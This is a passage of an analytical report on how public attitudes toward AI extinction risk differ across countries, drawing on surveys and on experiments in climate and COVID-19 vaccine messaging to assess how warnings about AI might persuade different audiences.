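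Attitudes toward AI vary among rich countries as well as between rich and poor ones. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States consistently more negative than those in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* similarly found distrust of AI companies almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries, with net trust at about 50 points in Africa, South America and Asia.

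### Belief in a danger to humanity

Comparable figures on extinction are much scarcer. The most useful come from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's nine-country *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which tested responses to an actual extinction warning. Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults online in each country in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ranged from 56% in South Korea to 40% in Germany.

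No more than 13% of people in any country disagreed with the warning, so at least 47% of Germans must have given a neutral answer or no opinion, compared with at least 31% of South Koreans.

People's general feeling about AI did not predict these answers well. More South Koreans expected AI to bring benefits than risks, while more Germans expected the opposite, but South Koreans were more willing to make preventing extinction a global priority. These views are consistent, because someone who thinks AI is powerful enough to transform medicine has some reason to think it is powerful enough to be dangerous. People can also agree that a risk deserves priority without thinking it is likely.

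In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked about both benefits and dangers in a survey mainly about military AI. The polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for eight of the countries.

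| Country | AI will bring economic growth | AI is likely to destroy many jobs | We risk losing control over our lives | Unchecked AI could pose existential threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4.29 | 5.47 | 5.31 | 5.65 |
| Britain | 4.51 | 5.36 | 5.34 | 5.60 |
| United States | 4.68 | 5.23 | 5.27 | 5.59 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 4.94 | 4.74 | 5.54 |
| Spain | 4.76 | 5.34 | 5.19 | 5.40 |
| Taiwan | 5.23 | 5.29 | 5.11 | 5.33 |
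| Germany | 4.44 | 4.49 | 5.05 | 5.03 |
| Italy | 4.45 | 5.10 | 5.12 | 4.85 |

All eight averages in the last column are above the midpoint of 4, though the word "unchecked" makes the statement easier to accept. Britain and America, where the public is very negative about AI in general, are level with France and Finland on this statement.

The three countries with the lowest averages, Germany, Italy and Taiwan, were also the three whose translations made the strongest or most literal claims, so their respondents may not be less worried than others. The German version states that uncontrolled AI *will* be an existential threat, where the English version uses "could". The Italian version refers to threats to human *survival*, which is more literal than "existential", a word people also use for anything very serious. The Taiwanese version also refers to survival.

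The jobs statement supports this explanation for Germany. The German version says that AI will destroy many jobs and cause high unemployment, while the English version says that this is "likely". The German average is 0.76 points below the mean of the other seven countries on jobs and 0.39 points below it on existential threats. The gap is 0.10 on losing control of our lives, where the German and English wordings match closely. The translation probably accounts for some of the difference on jobs, though Germans may also be less worried about them.

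Some evidence on China comes from students at elite universities, who ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction in the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. This low ranking does not seem peculiar to China. When one poll asked Americans a similar question, only about 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, fewer than picked any of the four other specific threats, and 42% picked nuclear war.

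The next table shows general feeling about AI alongside views of its larger dangers. GZERO Media reports that many people in the 15 countries Public First surveyed feared a future in which AI "takes control", but it doesn't give results by country, so India and Nigeria have no entry in the last column.

| Country | General feeling about AI | View of the larger dangers |
|---|---|---|
| China | Over 85% see more benefit than harm (Asterisk) | Elite students rank AI last among causes of extinction (Jamestown Foundation) |
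| India | 19% more concerned than excited (Axios) | – |
| Nigeria | Most hopeful of 15 countries (GZERO Media) | – |
| South Korea | 16% more concerned than excited (Axios) | 56% call extinction risk a global priority (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation) |
| Japan | More people see risks than benefits (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation) | 59% want experts to test powerful AI, the lowest of nine countries (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation) |
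| United States | About 50% more concerned than excited (Axios) | Average of 5.59 out of 7 for existential threats (Jungherr and colleagues) |
| Britain | Fourth most pessimistic of 15 countries (GZERO Media) | Average of 5.60 out of 7 for existential threats (Jungherr and colleagues) |

### Growth and expected gains

People may welcome AI where they expect it to make them better off. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that across 30 countries an average of 52% were excited about products that use AI, while 53% said AI made them nervous. Excitement seemed to go with economic outlook. GZERO Media links optimism in developing countries to hopes of growth and wider opportunities, and pessimism in rich ones to fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs. An office worker in Toronto could lose a job to AI, whereas a young Nigerian looking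 for a first job may expect AI to help them get one.

Wealth alone can't explain the pattern, since South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan are rich and fairly optimistic. Expected economic gain explains it better. Taiwan makes the chips that AI runs on, and it has the highest expectations of growth of the eight countries in Jungherr and colleagues' table. But expecting AI to help the economy is already a favorable view of it, so it isn't surprising that people in the same countries say they are excited by AI.

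Expected gain also doesn't seem to explain beliefs about extinction. Across those eight countries, the correlation between expecting growth and believing in existential threats is −0.06. With so few countries, it would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. Thirty countries would lower that threshold to about 0.36, but a correlation between countries still might not hold between individuals, and countries differ in many ways at once.

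### Trust and experience of use

Stanford HAI's report finds that the countries most optimistic about AI, in Southeast Asia, also trust their own governments most to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans trust theirs less. This too is a correlation between countries. Trust in government could make people optimistic about AI, or people who like AI could see fewer ways for a government to regulate it badly.

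Trust in the authorities might affect what people want done about a danger more than whether they believe in it. The Chinese students in the *Survey* seem to fit this idea. Of these students, 85% agreed that the government should regulate AI, and 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services. Only 6% supported a six-month pause on all research into large models, though this was broader than the pause the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. People who trust the authorities can take a warning seriously and still see no need to pause research, so a campaign that presents a pause as the obvious conclusion may lose listeners who had accepted the danger.

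International rivalry may have a similar effect. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who see more risk in AI to be less supportive of its military uses, but found them somewhat more supportive. The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, telling people that AI is dangerous could make some of them want their own side to have it first. Some respondents may also have given high ratings to everything, which would produce the same correlation.

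The evidence is mixed for another popular explanation, that people stop fearing AI once they use it. Morning Consult reports that in Japan, ChatGPT and Gemini each gained 15.5 points in their share of users over a year, and that trust rose at the same time. But Americans have become more negative about AI while finding more uses for it. The Next Web also notes that most people who said they distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Use probably makes people more favourable to AI when the product helps them and they have few other grievances against the companies, but two countries are too few to test that.

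### News, religion and stories about machines

News coverage could explain why English speakers are more negative about AI, since most prominent extinction warnings have come in English, from people at American companies or campaign groups. But if the warnings were responsible, one would expect Britain and America to stand out most on existential threats, and in Jungherr and colleagues' survey the French average is slightly higher than either. Coverage of jobs, data centres or the companies' owners might better explain this general negativity. To test this, researchers would have to measure what people in each country read and hear as well as what they think.

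Survey evidence gives little support to the idea that religion and fiction have made Japanese people more comfortable with AI. Commentators often point out that in Shinto, objects as well as living things can have spirits, and that Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy, a kindly robot, while Americans had *The Terminator*. But in 2023 more people in Japan expected risks than benefits from AI, as in America and Britain. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude research, cites a 2018 study in which Japanese respondents opposed using AI to bring up children or care for people because they thought those roles belonged to humans.

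Religion doesn't neatly explain the differences between the European countries either. Spain and Italy are both historically Catholic, yet their averages on existential threats differ by more than half a point, possibly because of the translation. *The Terminator* played in cinemas all over the world, so it doesn't readily explain why national averages differ, though stories may well affect which images come to mind when people hear a warning, as they did in Engagious' focus groups.

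### Reading Chinese optimism

The Chinese government promotes AI as a source of growth. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* describes a plan for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. State media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement, whose members smashed textile machines. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars. China also has no independent trade unions, which in other countries might organise workers who fear for their jobs.

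This could make Chinese optimism look greater than it is in two ways. People who never read about a crash may sincerely think self-driving cars are safe. Others may have doubts but hide them from pollsters in case their answers can be traced. An extinction warning might be news to the first group and welcome to the second, so the size of each group matters, but an ordinary survey can't tell them apart.

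Asterisk suggests a third possibility, that the enthusiasm is real but driven by fear. Many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and workers who remember them may rush to learn AI to avoid being left behind next time. In a poll, these workers would probably count as enthusiasts, just like people who expect AI to make life easier.

The student survey has a further limitation, because students at elite universities are better placed than most people to gain from AI. To help with comparison, the organisers translated many questions directly from Western polls, as one of them explained in a discussion of the *Survey*. The wording is therefore similar, but elite students in China are still a very different group from a cross-section of American adults.

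### Who answers, and how

Many international surveys are online only. Ipsos (2026), for example, interviewed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries in autumn 2025 for Google, which sells AI. In Britain nearly everyone is online, but in India or Nigeria an online sample tends to leave out poorer, older and rural people. The people it includes are the most likely to benefit from AI, so it may exaggerate how hopeful the country is about AI.

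Pew avoids much of this problem by interviewing people by telephone or face to face in other countries. Its finding of low concern in India, at 19%, therefore suggests that the pattern is not just a product of online panels. But it may partly reflect unfamiliarity with AI, since a median of 14% of adults across the 25 countries had heard or read nothing about it.

Interview methods may also help explain why surveys disagree about Italy. Pew found Italians as concerned as Americans, but the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that more Italians expected benefits than risks, and YouGov grouped Italy with the less negative countries. Pew did not rely on an online panel, and it asked a different question from the other two. Opinion may also have shifted between 2023 and 2025.

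Comparing countries is also difficult because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, and this habit is more common in some countries than in others. Jungherr and colleagues' data allow a rough check, because two of their statements about military force contradict each other. One says that using it is never justified, and the other says that the respondent's country should do everything in its power, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. British respondents answered consistently, averaging 3.66 on the first and 5.35 on the second, but Taiwanese respondents rated both similarly high, averaging 5.48 and 5.31.

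If a habit of agreeing adds about the same amount to every answer, subtracting one answer from another removes its effect. Taiwan's average for existential threats is 0.33 points above its average for four statements about AI's benefits. The difference is 1.04 points in the United States and 1.23 in Britain. So Taiwanese respondents seem much less worried about AI, relative to their hopes for it, than the raw averages suggest. The correction is crude because the translations differ and the habit may not affect every question equally.

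Survey questions can be worded to avoid the effect of people's habit of agreeing with statements. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society, on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", which gave them no statement to agree with. The same questionnaire asked how far people agree that AI requires regulation, and on that question a habit of agreeing would raise support.

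### The same experiment in three countries

A campaign needs to know how far a message moves people in each country, as well as their average views beforehand. Existential Risk Observatory's tests with American and Dutch participants were too small to compare the two countries. The best available evidence is Battiston and colleagues' experiment on automation and jobs in the United States, Germany and Italy.

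Respondents started with much the same knowledge and expectations in every country. Before showing anyone a message, the researchers paid people for correct answers to factual questions. In the control group, only 12% came close to the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and most guessed too high. Only 24% knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction rather than by following fixed rules or copying the brain. When asked to describe in their own words how automation and AI would affect work, 37% gave a pessimistic answer, 11% an optimistic one and 23% a balanced one. Most of the rest said they didn't know.

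The politician's gloomy statement raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the cheerful one lowered it by 2.6. Battiston and colleagues report similar findings in all three countries, despite their very different institutions. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use the same message in more than one country.

The result is only mildly encouraging because the groups were too small to compare countries precisely. Each message had about 900 readers per country, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two countries only if the effect was eight or nine points larger in one than in the other. That is more than the gloomy statement's whole effect, so the statement could have been twice as effective in Germany as in Italy without the researchers being able to tell. All three countries are also wealthy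 Western democracies, so the experiment provides little evidence about India or China. The message it tested was about jobs, and the results may not apply to arguments about other AI risks.

### What a study of extinction warnings would need

A comparable experiment on extinction would need countries that differ in more than language. The United States, Britain, South Korea, China, India and Nigeria would be a reasonable choice because they vary in wealth, trust and general attitudes to AI. In each country, researchers would randomly assign people to read an extinction warning, a message about lost jobs or an unrelated text of the same length. Multi-country experiments on climate messages show that such a project is feasible.

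Native speakers should write and test each version. A second translator should then translate it back into the original language, which would catch a "could" that had become "will". Researchers should ask separately how likely people think extinction is, how much priority it deserves and what they want done, because the Chinese students' answers suggest that views on one can differ from views on the others. Questions should offer two opposing answers where possible. Interviewers should visit people in places where many are offline.

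Cross-country studies should vary the messenger too. The Next Web reports that people trust AI models from their own country first, and they may also trust their own country's experts first. Half the readers in each country could see the warning from a local scientist and half from an American one. If the local scientist persuaded many more readers, the apparent national resistance to extinction warnings might be resistance to hearing them from Americans.

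In China, the study would also need to let people answer without revealing their opinion. One method is a list experiment. Half the participants see three harmless statements and report only *how many* they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as that AI could escape human control. If the first half agree with 1.4 statements on average and the second half with 1.7, about 30% agree with the sensitive one, though nobody has had to say so directly. The method is imprecise and needs large samples. It might also fail where people think that just taking part in a survey is risky.

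The whole project would be expensive because it needs so many participants. Reliably detecting a four-percentage-point difference between two countries in a warning's effect takes about 4,900 people per group in each country when opinion is evenly split. With three groups in each of six countries, the total is about 88,000 people, and comparing a local scientist with an American one would require more.

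Even that would only show whether the effect differs between countries. Six countries are too few to tell whether wealth, trust or something else is responsible. To find out, researchers could vary the suspected cause within a single country. They might, for example, tell half of their Indian participants that AI will bring rapid growth, tell the other half nothing about the economy, and then give everyone the same warning. If hearing about growth made the warning less effective, that would be much stronger evidence for expected gain as the explanation than a correlation across 30 countries.

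## What climate messaging shows

Researchers have tested messages about climate change for longer than messages about AI, and on far more people, so people who campaign on AI risk often look to that research for advice. The advice is never to frighten people without offering a remedy, to publicise what experts agree on, to act in line with your own warnings, and to keep the issue from becoming identified with one political party. Experiments support most of this advice, but the effects are usually smaller than it implies, and some depend on features of climate change that AI doesn't share.

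### Fear and the remedy

Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the theory behind the advice about fear. A fear appeal is a message that tries to scare people into doing something. People who hear one first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems slight, they stop paying attention. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they could manage it (self-efficacy).

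A man who thinks he is at risk of skin cancer, and that sunscreen prevents it, will probably wear sunscreen. If he thinks it is already too late, he may try to reduce his fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the danger or deciding that someone is manipulating him. Witte argues that people switch from reducing the danger to reducing their fear when the threat starts to outweigh the remedy, so a scarier message helps until then and does harm afterward.

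People who don't feel threatened don't act on a remedy. In 1988 American health authorities advised about 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but the public hardly responded. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments tried to reassure people about reactors, but many wanted practical information. In a French poll near two nuclear power stations, 11% of respondents wanted to know about the risk of an accident and 40% wanted to know what would protect them if one happened.

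Listeners may dread extinction from AI and have little idea what they could do about it, which makes it more like a reactor accident than like sunburn. On Witte's theory, warnings about it should therefore mostly produce denial. But Witte also counts "angry protests" by a reactor's neighbours as a way of controlling fear rather than danger. People campaigning for regulation would welcome such protests, even though health campaigners would consider them a failure.

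The experiments support about half of the theory. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour toward what the message recommended by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with a milder message or none. The average person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message included some assurance about the remedy and 0.21 when it didn't. So the assurance helped, but frightening messages still worked without it, and the analysis found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

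They didn't find Witte's switching point either. In 21 samples that allowed a comparison between high and moderate fear, the extra fear made no clear difference (−0.05, with a margin of error from −0.34 to 0.24). The margin is wide enough that the extra fear could still have done a fair amount of harm or good.

The review also bears on the theory that people shut out reminders of death. When researchers measured the effect on the same day, it was 0.16 for messages that mentioned death and 0.34 for messages that didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat these as equal because the margins of error overlap, but the overlap is slight, and a direct test would find the difference statistically significant. Mentioning death may therefore weaken a message, at least at first, though such messages still had a positive effect.

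Some health researchers still oppose fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, they argue that frightening messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. They can also point to an earlier review of eight comparisons that measured behaviour, which found an effect of 0.11 that could have been due to chance.

AI campaigners have two better reasons not to expect an effect of 0.29. The first is that most of the samples were students, and the effect in samples from the general population was only 0.14. The second is that about four fifths of the messages were about health. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) broke down 158 comparisons by subject and found an effect of 0.55 for cancer but 0.06 for the environment and society. One likely reason is that sunscreen protects whoever wears it,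 whereas cutting emissions only helps if many other people do it too. Calling a legislator about AI also only helps if many other people do it.

Bigsby and Albarracín also separated the two kinds of assurance. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included an assurance that the remedy works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people they could carry it out made no difference (0.29 with the assurance, 0.31 without). Only one experiment had varied the two independently, so this is mostly a comparison between studies. Still, it suggests that an AI campaign should spend more time explaining why limits on training would work than assuring people that calling a legislator is easy.

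It is hard to offer a remedy for AI risk that people easily understand. Everybody understands the advice to use a condom, but an international agreement on computing power needs a lot of explanation, and some experts doubt it would work.

### The dispute over doom

*Wages of Fear* (McQueen, 2018) explains that climate campaigners turned to fear to make a distant problem feel pressing. Critics called this fear-mongering and thought it counterproductive. The research did not settle the argument, and Grist reports that studies "have come to wildly different conclusions".

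Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer offered one explanation, summarised by Earth@Home, of why dire climate messages might fail. Many people believe that the world is just, orderly and stable. A story in which innocent people suffer an apocalypse contradicts that belief, and it is easier to doubt the story than to give up the belief. If Feinberg and Willer are right, warnings of extinction from AI should be especially easy to doubt, because they describe every child on Earth dying as a result of a few companies' haste.

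Other experiments found nearly the opposite. Faunalytics' *Impact Of Affective Endings Of Climate Change Appeals* describes a test of appeals with optimistic, pessimistic or fatalistic endings. Pessimistic endings stirred more emotion than optimistic ones, and people who felt more emotion also had more faith that action could make a difference. This pattern was stronger among moderates and conservatives, the groups that dire messages are expected to alienate. It is only a correlation, though, and people who already cared may have felt more of both.

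### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a much larger comparison, which explains some of the disagreement. They chose 11 interventions suggested by behavioural scientists and randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of them or to a control group that read a passage of literature. Everyone then answered the same questions and could do a tedious task to get real trees planted. For each tree, participants had to search a screen of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

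| Outcome | Most effective of the 11 | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Making it feel closer in time and place | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share a climate fact on social media | A "doom and gloom" message | 12.1 percentage points |
| Pages completed to plant trees (0 to 8) | None | None |

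Of the 11 interventions, the doom message was the best at getting people to share something, but it was also one of four after which people planted fewer trees. Both sides of the dispute therefore had a point, depending on which outcome they cared about. The same split may apply to Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Its audience was enormous, but audience size is a poor guide to how many readers would do anything difficult as a result.

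The fall in tree planting is weaker evidence against the doom message than it looks. The four interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, five interventions increased planting, but the doom message did not. Half of all participants also completed all eight pages, so the task could not measure any further enthusiasm from them.

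More worryingly, the doom message reduced support for climate policies among sceptics, those whose belief in climate change started below about 65 out of 100. This is a rare sign of backlash in a large experiment, and an exception to Coppock's finding that opposing groups move in the same direction. The researchers hadn't asked people what they believed beforehand and had to estimate it, so the result needs replicating.

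Backlash against doom messages could matter more for AI than for climate. The average participant's belief in climate change started at about 86 out of 100, which left few people in the range where doom messages backfired. Far fewer people start out convinced that AI is likely to cause extinction. But the AI experiments deserve more weight than an analogy with climate, and none of them found backlash on average.

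People who worked on climate messages have drawn different conclusions. The global study's researchers wrote in Scientific American that doom can lead to meaningful change if campaigners use it wisely. Psychologists writing for Resilience saw "very serious downsides to doomerism" and suspected that similar lessons applied to other issues, including public health. The tournament's results support the first view for sharing and the second for policy support among doubters. Nobody has run a study of this size on AI messages.

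A single message has very little effect, and this is the lesson most likely to carry over to AI. Experts chose these interventions because earlier research had found them effective, but the best of them moved belief and policy support by only two or three points. One of the 11, which corrected people's mistaken ideas about what others think, had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing. Making the danger feel near had the largest effect on belief about climate change, but in the UC Merced experiment an earlier date for job-replacing AI did not significantly increase alarm.

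Experts are also not very good at predicting what will get people to act. In a linked study, academics predicted the American results for belief and policy support better than the public did. But neither group predicted the effects on tree planting accurately compared with simple rules, such as assuming no effect. Confident forecasts about which AI message will get people to write to their legislators probably deserve similar skepticism.

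### Telling people that experts agree

A consensus message states how many experts agree on something. The most common one is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Sander van der Linden and colleagues use the gateway belief model to explain how these messages should work. In this model, people who hear the figure first raise their estimate of scientific agreement, which is the gateway belief. That change then leads them to become more convinced that climate change is real and caused by humans, worry about it more and support action.

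Critics point to experiments in which people changed their estimates of scientific agreement but not their own beliefs. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (Kerr and Wilson, 2018) itself includes one such experiment. New Zealand psychology students read a one-sentence message saying that either 97% or 63% of climate scientists agreed. The 97% message raised the average estimate of agreement from 79% to 92%, and the 63% message lowered it from 79% to 67%. But average belief in human-caused climate change, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.47 after the 97% message and 5.44 after either the 63% message or no message.

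Kerr and Wilson nevertheless report support for the model, because they split the message's total effect on belief into an indirect and a direct effect. The indirect effect works through perceived agreement, and is calculated by multiplying the message's effect on perceived agreement by the amount belief rises with perceived agreement. The direct effect covers any other way the message changes belief. For the 97% message, the indirect effect was 0.16 points but the total was only about 0.03, so the direct effect must have been roughly −0.13, cancelling most of the indirect effect.

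Whether this counts as support depends on *b*. Random assignment means that *a* is a true effect of the message, but students' beliefs about scientific agreement were not randomly assigned. Students who already believed in climate change may have been more willing to accept that scientists did too, which would make *b* too large. Kerr and Wilson adjusted for students' earlier estimates of agreement but had not measured their earlier beliefs about climate change. They reasonably reply that their students were already quite convinced, so the message could not have persuaded them much further.

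The same experiment gives some support to that reply. Students guessed that about 57% of food scientists thought genetically modified food was safe to eat. A message putting the figure at 97% raised the estimate to 87%, and belief that the food is safe was 4.37 out of 7 among those who read it, compared with 4.02 in the control group. Consensus messages seem to do more when people don't already know what experts think. (The 97% figure for food was not a real estimate. Kerr and Wilson chose it to match the climate message.)

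*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested the 97% message on 10,527 people. The last column of the table shows what percentage of the control group the average reader of the message would have outscored, where 50% means no effect.

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Share of control group outscored |
|---|---|---|
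| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The effect shrinks with each step away from the number in the message, and there is no reliable effect on public action. Two thirds of the people in these convenience samples had degrees, so a less educated public might respond differently. Encouragingly, the message corrected the estimates of right-leaning people, and of people who distrusted climate scientists, at least as well as anyone else's. They had started with lower estimates, so they had further to move.

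A second version of the message, which added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, did no better than the original. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may be too low to convince anyone further, since even a little visible dissent can weaken such messages. People may also have had little to learn, because their average guess was only about four points too low.

AI campaigners have no figure on extinction comparable to the 97% consensus that climate campaigners quote. Their most accurate figure is something like "about half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 10% or more". A percentage of people giving a percentage is hard to take in, and this one also shows listeners that the experts are divided. The climate figure concerns warming that scientists have measured, whereas the AI figure concerns a forecast, which a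 sensible listener might discount even if every expert shared it.

The effect of an honest message about how many AI experts worry about extinction would probably depend on what people had guessed before. Someone who thought only a few cranks worried could find "about half" startling, while someone who had assumed near-unanimity would revise downward. That revision may not make people less concerned, since the 63% climate message lowered estimates of agreement without lowering belief. A useful and fairly cheap next step would be to poll the public on what they think AI researchers believe.

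The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement works differently from a consensus message. Kerr and Wilson distinguish two rules of thumb, that experts can be trusted and that a majority is usually right. A list of famous signatories relies only on the first, because it doesn't show how many experts declined to sign. This makes it more defensible than an inflated claim of consensus, but opponents can produce a list of their own.

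### Hypocrites and unexpected speakers

Climate researchers have also studied whether it matters if speakers follow their own advice. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016) had people read about a climate researcher who advised the public to use less energy. When the researcher had a large carbon footprint, participants found the advice less credible and were less willing to follow it. In a 2019 paper, they found that a large footprint also reduced support for the policies a speaker recommended, but that speakers who had since reduced their footprint recovered most of their credibility.

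The parallel with AI is only partly sound. A scientist who flies to conferences adds a negligible amount to global warming, whereas the head of a leading AI company is building the technology he says might kill everyone. If listeners judge AI executives the way Attari's participants judged the researcher, they should penalise the executives more. The finding about reform would then favour someone like Coxon, who stopped. But Attari and her colleagues mainly studied advice, and people can ignore a hypocrite's advice while still believing his account of the danger, as they might with a smoker who says, correctly, that cigarettes kill.

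In a survey experiment by Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018), people read statements in which Republicans, Democrats or scientists corrected climate misinformation. The Republicans' corrections did most to persuade people that scientists agree about climate change. This fits older research on speakers who argue against their own interest. The effect occurs only if the audience knows which side the speaker is expected to take, and for most of the AI debate neither party took a side.

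The biggest difference between the climate and AI cases is the industry's position. Fossil fuel companies mostly played down the danger, so pointing out their motives made the scientists' warning more believable. Kerr and Wilson describe a technique based on this, in which campaigners "inoculate" people by warning them that vested interests will make misleading claims about scientific disagreement. AI campaigners can't use it in the same way. Some of the companies that profit from AI are raising the alarm, so listeners who have learned to suspect commercial motives may distrust the warning. AI experts also do disagree about extinction, so campaigners can't accurately call it misleading when opponents say so.

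### How climate became a party issue

The lesson about parties applies to AI risk better than most lessons from climate messaging, because it doesn't depend on a scientific consensus or a hostile industry. In the late 1980s Republican and Democratic voters were not far apart on climate change. Politicians then took sides in public. Voters followed their own party's leaders, and some also moved away from the other party's. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula linked the growth of Republican scepticism to news coverage in which Democratic politicians spoke up for climate action. If that is right, well-meaning support from one party's leaders can turn the other party's voters against a cause, even when those voters' own leaders say little about it.

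Until recently, AI was a less partisan subject than climate. A June 2025 paper by researchers affiliated with the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans' views of AI science were less divided by party than their views of climate science or of science in general. Dror Walter, who led the work, said AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

In September 2026, Donald Trump's hoax statement and Bernie Sanders's promised bill moved AI toward the kind of partisan divide seen on climate change, though not as far, since most Republicans still want safety standards. A campaign that wants to keep their support has reason to feature conservative speakers early, before people associate the issue with Sanders. Because Trump's statement also gave Republicans a party line to break with, a Republican who now says the danger is real would be much closer to the unexpected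 speakers Benegal and Scruggs tested than the same person would have been in August.

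## What vaccine messaging shows

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans of both parties largely agreed on what to do. In March 2020, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025, *Endorsements vs. information*). By October 2021, 91% of Democrats but only 62% of Republicans had received a vaccine (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023, *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*). Campaigners for AI regulation would like to avoid a similar split. Researchers were testing vaccine messages as the parties diverged, and some could check whether people later got vaccinated, whereas most studies of AI messages record only what people say.

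### Endorsements by politicians

Baxter-King and colleagues ran ten experiments with 85,191 American respondents between 2020 and 2022. Some respondents learned that a well-known person had endorsed a vaccine, while others read official guidance or facts about the virus. The table shows the effects of some of these messages compared with a control group.

| Message | Date | Outcome | Average effect | Difference between parties |
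|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump endorses a vaccine | October 2020 | Intention to get vaccinated | −9.2 points | Large |
| Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist, endorses it | October 2020 | Same | +5.5 points | None found |
| Joe Biden endorses it | Spring 2021 | Same, among unvaccinated people | −9.7 points | None clear |
| Barack Obama endorses it | Spring 2021 | Same | −10.9 points | None clear |
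| Official guidance on masks | June 2021 | Support for the recommended rule | +6.0 points | None found |
| Facts about a winter surge and boosters | Late 2022 | Intention to get a booster | Over +8 points | None found |

Trump's endorsement made strong Republicans keener on the vaccine and Democrats much less keen. By the following spring, the researchers could ask only people who were still unvaccinated, and endorsements from Biden and Obama put off even the Democrats among them. Perhaps these Democrats had weak ties to their party, or took any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine. The researchers hadn't preregistered their analyses, so the surprising results need to be replicated. But facts and guidance, when they had any effect, moved Republicans and Democrats by similar amounts, as Coppock's earlier work would predict.

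Vaccine endorsements worked better when they came from the audience's own side. Sophia Pink and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans to see Republican politicians endorse the vaccine, Democratic politicians endorse it, or neutral material. Vaccination intentions were about 7% higher among those who saw the Republican endorsements than among those who saw the Democratic ones, and nearly 6% higher than among those who saw neutral material. The Democratic endorsements made Republicans less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated.

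*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that, among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters, a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine made people more likely to say "yes" when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. But *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* reports only mixed evidence, from an April 2021 trial, that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives. The researchers suspected that opinions had hardened by then.

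Larsen and colleagues tested whether Trump could change behaviour as well as intentions. In October 2021 they spent almost $100,000 on a 27-second YouTube advertisement made largely of news clips about Trump recommending the vaccine, including an interview on Fox News. They showed it in 1,014 randomly chosen counties with low vaccination rates. These counties averaged 103 more vaccinations than similar counties that didn't get the advertisement, or about 104,000 more in total, at a cost of less than a dollar each.

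It would be a remarkable return, but the margin of error runs from about 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more.

Taken literally, the estimate means that one in 58 people who saw the advertisement got vaccinated because of it, although only about one in eight showings ran to the end. The study also didn't test a version without Trump, so an ordinary advertisement might have worked as well. The effect seemed weaker in the counties that had voted most heavily for him, possibly because people there faced more pressure from neighbours who opposed the vaccine.

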